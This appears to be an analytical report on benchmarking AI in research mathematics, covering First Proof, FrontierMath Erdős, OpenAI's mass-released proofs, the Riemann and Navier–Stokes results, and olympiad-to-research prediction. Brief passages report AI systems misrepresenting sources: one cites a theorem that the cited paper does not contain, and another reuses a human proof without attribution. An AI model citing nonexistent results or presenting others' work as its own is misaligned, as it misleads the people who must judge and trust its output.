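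Every question with a known answer still comes with another guarantee, that somebody has already solved it. For the 25 August questions from papers that resolved open problems, this had been true for only a few weeks, so GPT-6.1 Sol's success on them is much closer to research than an olympiad medal is. Still, a published solution means the problem was within reach of existing methods. Mathematicians working on an open problem don't know that, and most of the problems they try don't lead to a paper that month. The question also includes every necessary definition and assumption, which the original researchers may have spent months finding.

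*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) collects conjectures that mathematicians made themselves, rather than questions that a language model extracted from papers. MathArena's August update also favours questions that people had already asked, but a model still selects and words them.

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham considers the whole format obsolete for leading models and recommends giving up at least one of its usual features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or tasks that human experts do better than AI. A test that adds images, for example, can still have known answers. His colleagues laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, then asked models at which step of the manual each piece first appears. The best models scored about 40%, although the task seems to take people well under half an hour.

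None of these tests requires a model to choose its own question. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this ability informally by giving four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to find a topic and write a post for the MathArena blog. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote technically strong posts, but each post focused on a single problem and was too technical for a general reader. GLM-5.3 made a moderately interesting observation but explained it very badly. Only Claude Opus produced a highly relevant post with new insights, though it still needed editing.

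## Can research itself serve as the test?

Most tests built from published papers rely on questions with short answers. Evaluators can instead give models work that researchers need done, then judge the result by checking a proof, running an experiment or asking a panel of experts. The work can be proving a lemma from an unfinished paper, solving an open problem, designing a protein or doing a routine task in a company's research department.

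### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had solved each question with a proof of about five pages or less but had kept the answers off the internet. They posted encrypted answers and unlocked them about a week later. Most of the questions were lemmas, many of them too small to publish alone but necessary for a larger paper. The ten questions are drawn from those mathematicians work on, but only from those with short proofs and a statement of at most a page.

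The mathematicians also put the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think and commented on the best answer to each. Only two of these answers were complete and essentially correct. One, in numerical linear algebra, needed less computation than the solution by Tammy Kolda, who set the question. Kolda then found its main idea in an earlier paper that the model didn't cite. Other answers solved an easier question. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a pattern given by a certain formula but doesn't itself use the formula. The best answer was a standard method that used it.

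Anyone could try the questions, but nobody formally graded the entries or checked how much people had helped the models. OpenAI submitted answers from an internal model and acknowledged that, for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) credits the company with five solutions, but that count is not comparable with a score from single, unaided attempts.

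### The second batch

For the second batch, in the spring of 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran the tests themselves:

1. Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and wrote down in advance how hard and how original they thought each solution was.
2. They tried each problem on leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.
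3. Four AI systems each received the ten problems and had 24 hours to answer, with no human help.
4. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees.

One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft, check and revise an answer. The rules allowed only publicly available models, and the organisers published the code, logs and referee reports. According to Nature, this was the first test to use research-level problems that were absent from the training data and have mathematicians formally grade the answers.

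The referees used the verdicts of a mathematics journal: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A gap in a proof was minor if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix it without a second review.

| System | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
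| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

The systems passed seven different problems between them. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as six or seven because some solutions were close to the pass line. Errors in OpenAI's service also stopped ProofCouncil from submitting anything on Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved almost flawlessly. In later comparisons, First Proof credits ProofCouncil with seven problems.

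The harnesses did little to improve on the model they were built around. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, including one in probability where its proof was new and reached a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. Ten problems are too few to show that ProofCouncil is better in general.

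Problem 3 shows how much judgement the grading required. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept with probability $p$, independently of the others. The problem is to find the values of $p$ for which, whatever the weights are, the kept weights total at least $p$ with probability at least $p$.

With three weights of 1/3 and $p$ between 1/3 and 1/2, the total reaches $p$ only if at least two weights survive, which happens with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This is less than $p$ whenever $p$ is below 1/2, so the rule fails throughout that range. With two weights of 1/2 and $p$ between 1/2 and 1, both must survive, which happens with probability $p^2$, so the rule fails there too.

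The rule may hold for every $p$ up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only up to $10^{-46}$, by connecting it with an old conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil missed this connection. It proved the rule for $p = 1/k$, where $k$ is any positive whole number, and for $p = 2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. Neither proof covers every case the other does. ProofCouncil's proof could not have been judged with an answer key, and the three referees passed it with minor revisions.

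In other solutions, the systems often wrote out the routine steps in detail and treated the hard one only briefly. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its attempted proof of Problem 4, by the geometer Larry Guth, on a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper does not contain that theorem, which was essentially the statement to be proved.

A pass did not always mean an original solution, either. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil kept Schwartz's terms and the labels in his argument but did not cite his paper. The organisers write that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism, but a correct proof passed even if its citations were bad.

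### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a third test, held in October 2026 with five systems and ten new problems whose proofs ran to at most 12 pages. It reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven from a single query for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000.

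This time, wrong answers lost points. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should submit a proof only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems unanswered. Referees also gave separate marks for exposition and for crediting earlier work. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

ProofCouncil solved all but one of the problems, so First Proof may soon be too easy to rank the best systems. The organisers can choose harder problems, but then scores from different batches will not be comparable. They already raised the limit on proof length between June and October.

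### Success rates without an answer key

First Proof's referees could consult a human solution. For an open problem there is none, so evaluators check each proof on its own merits and calculate

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{problems with a result that survives checking}}{\text{problems given to the model}}$$

AI companies usually announce how many problems their models solved, but not how many they attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems where there had been no progress for at least a decade. Each result cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". It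 cites a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who also complained of undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and uncertainty about how much of a solution was already in the literature.

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark measures how many problems a model can solve from a set chosen in advance. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, selected 68 of the 652 still unsolved, based on their importance and difficulty. A model has $300 and 72 hours for each problem and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none.

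Epoch AI then made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups, and brought the number of solved problems to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. A company could report only the successful runs, accurately, and still make solving these problems look far less expensive than it was.

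A low score on such a benchmark is hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest possible score. Some of the 68 problems may be beyond any current method. Others may have a proof that a model could write in ordinary language but not in Lean. An OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the argument used.

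The label "open" is not fully reliable either. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems in Bloom's catalogue changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier. A model that finds a forgotten proof has done something useful, but it has not shown that it could have proved the result itself.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published by far the largest set of AI results on open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased internal model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one agent.

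News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. The repository contains 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Each group covers one problem or a few closely related ones, often in several papers. For example, Fortnow's selection in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has 40 groups in theoretical computer science, containing 73 papers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

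Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of full solutions at 63% of the 372 and special cases at another 27%. Lean proofs accompany 42%. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000, % |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3 |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4 |
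| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9 |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9 |

These rates are approximate because a group may cover more than one of the 4,000 problems. The results in the last row are the best supported, but when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI warns in its notes to the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. One mistake can also affect several results. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new papers in the release.

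This is much better evidence than the August release because OpenAI disclosed how many attempts it made. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about eleven times higher. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance it gave the model on the others.

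An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The drop to about 9% is not evidence that the model got worse, because nothing shows that the two sets of problems were equally hard. A problem's fame is not a reliable measure of its difficulty. The release includes results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. That is at least 18% of the problems the model attempted from that group, compared with about 8% of the rest.

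### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known AI results of 2026 concern two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

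The Riemann hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread, have real part 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver near the edge of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues note that this result did not come from the standard procedure, so it should not count towards the success rate for the 4,000 problems. A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

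These results show that AI can help solve problems of this importance, but a single success is a poor measure of how often a system succeeds. Even one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other famous problems their systems tried.

Evaluators also cannot repeat the test fairly on later models, whose training data will contain the proof. Effort is hard to compare, too. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years, while an average result in the October release took three hours.

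Disputes over credit make it harder still to tell what the AI did. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. In November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A proof is just as valid if a crucial idea came from people, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

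### Laboratory results and daily work

In the experimental sciences, laboratory experiments can check a model's answers. OpenAI had its general-purpose models design proteins to attach to chosen targets, then tested the designs in a laboratory (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, November 2026). Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

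A protein designer can test many candidates and needs only one that works, so an 11% success rate can be useful even though it would be a terrible exam score. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. In practice, some targets are much harder than others, so a single average can hide failures on the hard ones.

Specialised biology models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the figure does not measure GPT-6.2 alone. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, OpenAI would need to run the specialised models without it on the same targets and test the same number of designs. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, which must work safely in the body.

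OpenAI has also measured how often its agents complete tasks for its own researchers. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success in October was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

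These tasks have no exam features built in, and a researcher wanted each one done. But the researchers also decide which tasks to hand over, so the test changes as the models do. The score will understate improvement if researchers give better models harder tasks, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit the agents. If monitoring made up 40% of the tasks and serving code 60%, the overall success rate would be 47%. Reversing those shares would raise it to 57%, with no change in the agents.

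Giving every new model the same sample of past tasks would solve this problem. But OpenAI would have to keep the finished work out of the training data, and the sample would gradually become less typical of what its researchers do.

### The price of realism

Expert grading is the main practical obstacle. Williams told Howlett that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Thirty mathematicians met for two days to grade the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch, none longer than 12 pages. At that rate, grading OpenAI's 722 papers would take about 1,100 expert-days, and the zeta-function paper has 199 pages.

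Lean removes most of this work where a formal proof exists. Epoch AI also maintains a set of open problems whose solutions a program can test. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts towards the headline score only after a mathematician has also confirmed it.

Difficulty is harder to fix than grading. An olympiad has hundreds of contestants whose results show how hard each problem was. A research problem may have only one or two people who ever tried it. The mathematicians in First Proof's second batch reported how long their solutions had taken them, or would take a good graduate student:

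| Problem | Human time | AI systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks (estimate for a student) | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

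The time humans needed to solve a problem predicts the results for the easiest problems but not for harder ones. Problem 6 took two mathematicians months of serious effort, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which took Guth less than a week of full-time work. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on human solving time to make a new batch of problems as hard as the last one.

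### The Fields medallists' objection

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, object to using famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies' push to solve them harms mathematics.

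In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) illustrated the difference in April with one of his own theorems. Proving it was easy, but it was hard to sense that something like it should be true and to find definitions that made it simple to state. Other mathematicians later developed those definitions in a 700-page book. A benchmark that rewarded only proofs would have rated the theorem easy and given no credit for the definitions.

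A proof can still lead to understanding when a machine finds it first. Mathematicians learn from a correct answer which approaches are worth studying, and they may be able to reuse ideas from the argument. OpenAI reports that its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture has already inspired further work. Kolda planned to borrow from the AI answer in the first batch of First Proof.

Evaluators can measure the same ability without competing with mathematicians to solve famous problems. First Proof uses results that mathematicians have already proved, so it doesn't take a discovery away from them.

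This answers the objection to famous problems better than it answers the point about understanding, because correct proofs can be of little help to a reader. One referee wrote that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 6 followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". In the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but referees gave a third of its solutions negative average marks for exposition. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing the ability to produce good conjectures and definitions.

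## Does olympiad success predict research success, in people and in AI?

Olympiad success does predict research success in people, at least in mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They matched the names to records of mathematics doctorates and to counts of publications and citations up to 2015. About 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics.

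The average score was 16 out of 42. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. For the chance of a doctorate, the increase was 1.3 percentage points per point on the two hardest problems and 0.9 on the other four, but this difference could be due to chance.

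Olympiad scores predict outcomes better for groups than for individuals. Contestants who scored one standard deviation higher, about 11 points, were 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, which implies a correlation of only about 0.3. The difference is larger at the very top, where gold medallists with a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best doctoral programmes. But this figure is based on 145 gold medallists and a handful of prizes.

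Individual careers give mixed evidence. Jacob Tsimerman had a perfect IMO score in 2004 and won a Fields Medal in 2026, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Riehl writes in Scientific American that she did not make the US team but still became a mathematics professor.

### What the IMO study can show about cause

A high score may reveal ability that a student already had, or it may help the student's career by building confidence and making it easier to get into better universities. Agarwal and Gaule tested part of the second idea by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver. The better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −3.5 to 6.3). Medals therefore don't seem to explain the link between scores and research success, though they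 may have a small effect.

This comparison cannot show whether olympiad training makes people better at research, because the students on both sides of a cutoff had trained. The study also does not separate talent from practice. It does show that opportunity matters, since participants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries who had the same score.

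Kevin Buzzard's remark that an IMO gold medal did not equip him to help research mathematicians fits these results. The study measured what contestants achieved over the following decades, after university and usually a doctorate. An IMO score can predict how far a student will get with that training even if it is a poor measure of the student's research ability beforehand.

### The other olympiads

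The evidence is much weaker for the sciences. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) looked for past olympiad participants among 2,125 people who won major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. They also checked how many of the top 100 scorers in each olympiad in 2000 went on to earn a doctorate.

| Olympiad | Top scorers with a doctorate, % | Major prizes won by past participants |
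|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65 | about 88 |
| Physics | 66 | 9 |
| Chemistry | 66 | 1 |
| Informatics | 46 | 10 |
| Biology | 48 | 0 |

Top scorers in physics and chemistry earned doctorates as often as those in mathematics, but they rarely won major prizes. IMO medallists won these prizes at about 30 times the rate of people with undergraduate degrees from ten leading universities, and informatics medallists at about ten times. Physics medallists had a small, statistically uncertain advantage, and chemistry and biology medallists had no detectable advantage. Only about one in 4,000 graduates of those universities won such a prize, so the data cannot rule out a threefold advantage in chemistry or biology.

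The biology olympiad began only in 1990, so its alumni may still be too young to have won many prizes, although alumni of the informatics olympiad, which began in 1989, have already won ten. Mathematics competitions may also select more strongly because more students enter them. About 18 million students take part in Brazil's national mathematics olympiad for public schools.

Another possible reason is that success in experimental science depends more on equipment and luck. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because IMO participants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics. But those were only an eighth of the prizes they won, and some may have been for theoretical work.

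### Why the human evidence may not carry over

A high IMO score may predict research success in people because of other traits that often accompany it, and AI models may lack those traits. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, says that test designers calibrate tests on people, so the scores may not mean the same thing for a model. It adds that the ability a test measures may take a different form in a machine.

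One difference between people and models is how much they can practise. Tsimerman practised olympiad problems for five hours a day after school. Even at that rate, a student has time for only a few thousand hours, so a top score suggests that the student learns quickly, which also helps in research. A developer can give a model as much practice as the budget allows, and SU-01 trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general ability to reason.

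Models and students also differ in what they can recall. Burnham of Epoch AI points out that Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO was related to Gabriel graphs, a specialised topic. Models recognised the connection, which the organisers probably did not expect any student to make. The models still couldn't solve the problem, but on another problem such knowledge could replace the insight that the organisers meant to test.

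Models also combine strengths and weaknesses in unusual ways. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for education, reports that InnoSpark-235B scored 81.0% on MATH-500 but only 13.3% to 20.0% on the 2024 to 2026 AIME papers, even though both tests consist of competition problems for high-school students.

Evidence about people cannot settle whether contest scores predict research success in AI, but evaluators can measure the relationship directly by giving the same models both olympiad and research problems. A model can attempt both sets in the same week, whereas Agarwal and Gaule had to allow at least 15 years for people's careers to develop.

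It is hard to find enough independent models. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same web text as their rivals use, and aim it at known benchmarks. A hundred related models can therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred students.

### Do contest and research scores rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying ability could account for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests.

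Release dates inflate such figures, because newer models do better on almost any test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured this effect on twelve benchmarks covering academic knowledge, coding, long documents and professional work. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the tests' shared variation, and release date alone explained half the differences between models on that factor.

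Zhu then hid each of the four tests of professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. Using three factors instead of one improved the predictions slightly, lowering the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. Benchmarks therefore seem to contain only a little information beyond general ability.

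To find out whether contest scores say anything extra about research, one can calculate a partial correlation. Let $r_{CR}$ be the correlation between contest and research scores, and let $r_{CG}$ and $r_{RG}$ be their correlations with general ability. The correlation that remains after removing general ability is

$$\frac{r_{CR} - r_{CG}\,r_{RG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{CG}^2)(1 - r_{RG}^2)}}$$

The median correlation between a benchmark and Epoch AI's overall index is 0.90. If the contest and research tests each correlate with general ability at 0.90 and with each other at 0.79, their correlation after controlling for general ability is about −0.1, and the contest score adds nothing useful. If they correlate with each other at 0.89, the controlled correlation is 0.42, and the contest score adds a good deal. The answer therefore depends on differences too small to measure well with current samples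 of models. Neither Epoch AI nor Zhu reports this calculation for olympiad and research tests.

The closest comparison comes from Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, a benchmark of new mathematics problems. Its Mini set has 702 questions, from high-school olympiad to early graduate level, and its Challenge set has 340 graduate-level and research-adjacent ones. A third set, Refusal, contains 99 flawed questions, and a model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. Six of the eleven models tested scored as follows:

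| Model | Mini, % | Challenge, % | Refusal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7 | 30.4 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70.7 | 18.4 | 35.4 |
| GLM-5 | 63.1 | 9.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.2 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | 10.4 | 26.6 |

Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between Mini and Challenge is 0.89. The models are close in age, so release date is less of a confounder than usual. The correlation between Mini and Refusal is only 0.40, which could be chance with so few models. GLM-5 came first on Refusal but ninth on Challenge.

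Every model scored between 35 and 54 points lower on Challenge than on Mini, but their ranking hardly changed. A large drop is therefore not evidence that contest scores fail to predict research performance. *Riemann-Bench* contrasts models' near-perfect AIME scores with their low scores on its research problems. This shows that the models found the research problems harder, but not whether models with better contest scores also do better on research problems.

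Some of the agreement between Mini and Challenge may come from their shared design, since both require short answers and use the same LLM judge. Son and colleagues also chose Challenge questions that several large open models had failed, and two of those models are among the eleven compared. Without those two, the correlation is still 0.88. The study doesn't measure general ability separately, so general ability could explain much of the correlation.

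Other analyses suggest that mathematical skill is partly separate from general ability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compared models' results in many subjects with a general trait and found that results in school and college mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, weaker pattern in which some models did relatively well at operating computers but relatively badly at vision and the hardest mathematics.

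Abilities may also have become more distinct since developers began training models specifically to reason. Krakauer found that the main factor's share of the variation on four older tests fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but the 64% figure is based on only four models.

Contest scores probably add some information about a model's ability in research mathematics, as long as the contest is hard enough to separate the models. They appear to be much less useful for predicting whether a model will notice a badly posed question.

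### Checking the forecasts of July 2025

The 2025 IMO golds started an argument about what would follow, and events have since tested several of the predictions. Before the contest, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called this "pure fantasy". They wrote that the only theorem an AI system had proved on its own was the Robbins conjecture, a result of middling importance proved in 1996.

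Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." Besides the far longer timescale of research, he listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as likely obstacles, but said some of them might soon be overcome.

Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had verified every step.

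Schmidt was roughly right about the timing, since the biggest results came only a few months after his deadline. By the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, and one AI system had passed six of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch. These systems did not choose their own problems, so one can dispute the term "world-class mathematician", but "pure fantasy" was badly wrong.

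Litt's forecast was more careful. It was about what a gold medal gave people reason to believe in July 2025, and a proof sixteen months later doesn't show that it was unreasonable. But anyone who took it to mean that such a proof was far away would have been wrong.

The sceptics had a better argument about the nature of research. Davis and Marcus wrote that the skills the IMO tests are useful in original mathematics but "far from the most important". The successes of 2026 don't refute this, because most of them were solutions to problems people had already stated, and solving such problems is the part of research most like an olympiad.

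The results do weaken another assumption from 2025, when Burnham of Epoch AI doubted that long, laborious arguments would work on most interesting mathematics. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". An enormous amount of routine work may therefore be enough to settle even a famous problem, though the proof may also contain an important new idea that nobody has found yet.

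Riehl wrote in August 2025 that she would be happy for AI to try her own problems, but only if a computer could check the results. A Lean proof meets that condition, even if no person can read it.

### Why research success followed

The research results came after the golds, but that alone does not show that the golds predicted them. Over the same months, models grew, training methods changed, and developers added tools and extra agents.

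New training best explains both kinds of success. Davis and Marcus quote Google DeepMind as saying that it trained its 2025 IMO model with new methods that used more data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Google DeepMind also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. If such training also improves research, a rising olympiad score is a useful early sign of progress, even if practice on contest problems contributes little. SU-01's small gain on research questions is only weak evidence that such practice helps directly.

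Tools clearly helped on some tests, such as the Leipzig questions, but most of the results did not need large teams of agents. On First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did nearly as well from a single prompt as the best system built around it, and most of OpenAI's October results also came from single prompts. The Navier–Stokes proof, which used thousands of agents, may be an exception.

Human guidance is the hardest factor to judge. Alpöge, a research mathematician, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and Williams describes the proof as their joint discovery. Outsiders would need the full record of that work to tell who supplied the main ideas. Guidance cannot explain the results on First Proof's later batches, where nobody was allowed to help the systems.

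OpenAI's record fits the idea that the developers with the best contest scores also lead in research, but Anthropic's does not. Claude Opus 4.5 came tenth of the eleven models on Soohak's Mini set, and Claude Opus 4.6 earned less than half the marks on the March 2026 USAMO, where GPT-5.5 earned nearly all of them. Eight months after that exam, a newer Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The earlier scores may have been accurate for the models tested, but they did not predict well what Anthropic would achieve within a year.

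Epoch AI took the Claude models' relative weakness in mathematics as slight evidence that developers must work on each ability separately. Anthropic's later success in mathematics fits this view if the company invested heavily in the subject, but it could also be the result of an improvement in general ability.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

In mathematics, a better reasoner can finish a piece of research without experiments. The same is true in some theoretical physics, but most work in chemistry and biology has to wait for experimental results. Suppose a project takes three months of reading and reasoning and nine months of laboratory work. A system that did all the reasoning instantly would only cut the total from twelve months to nine.

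Better reasoning could save much more time if it reduced the number of experiments. If the same system also halved the laboratory work by choosing better experiments, the project would take four and a half months. But this gain depends on experimental design, which olympiad theory papers hardly test. Even OpenAI's protein designs needed laboratory tests to show which ones bound to their targets.

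The human evidence also gives less reason to expect olympiad success to carry over to research outside mathematics. Models have reached medal-level scores on several of the science theory exams that Zhao and colleagues used, but people with medals in chemistry and biology have not been measurably more likely to win major prizes. A direct test for AI would be to give several models the same laboratory problem and budget, then compare the usefulness of their experiments with their olympiad scores. The test should include models of similar age and general ability, since otherwise the newest would probably do best on both measures.
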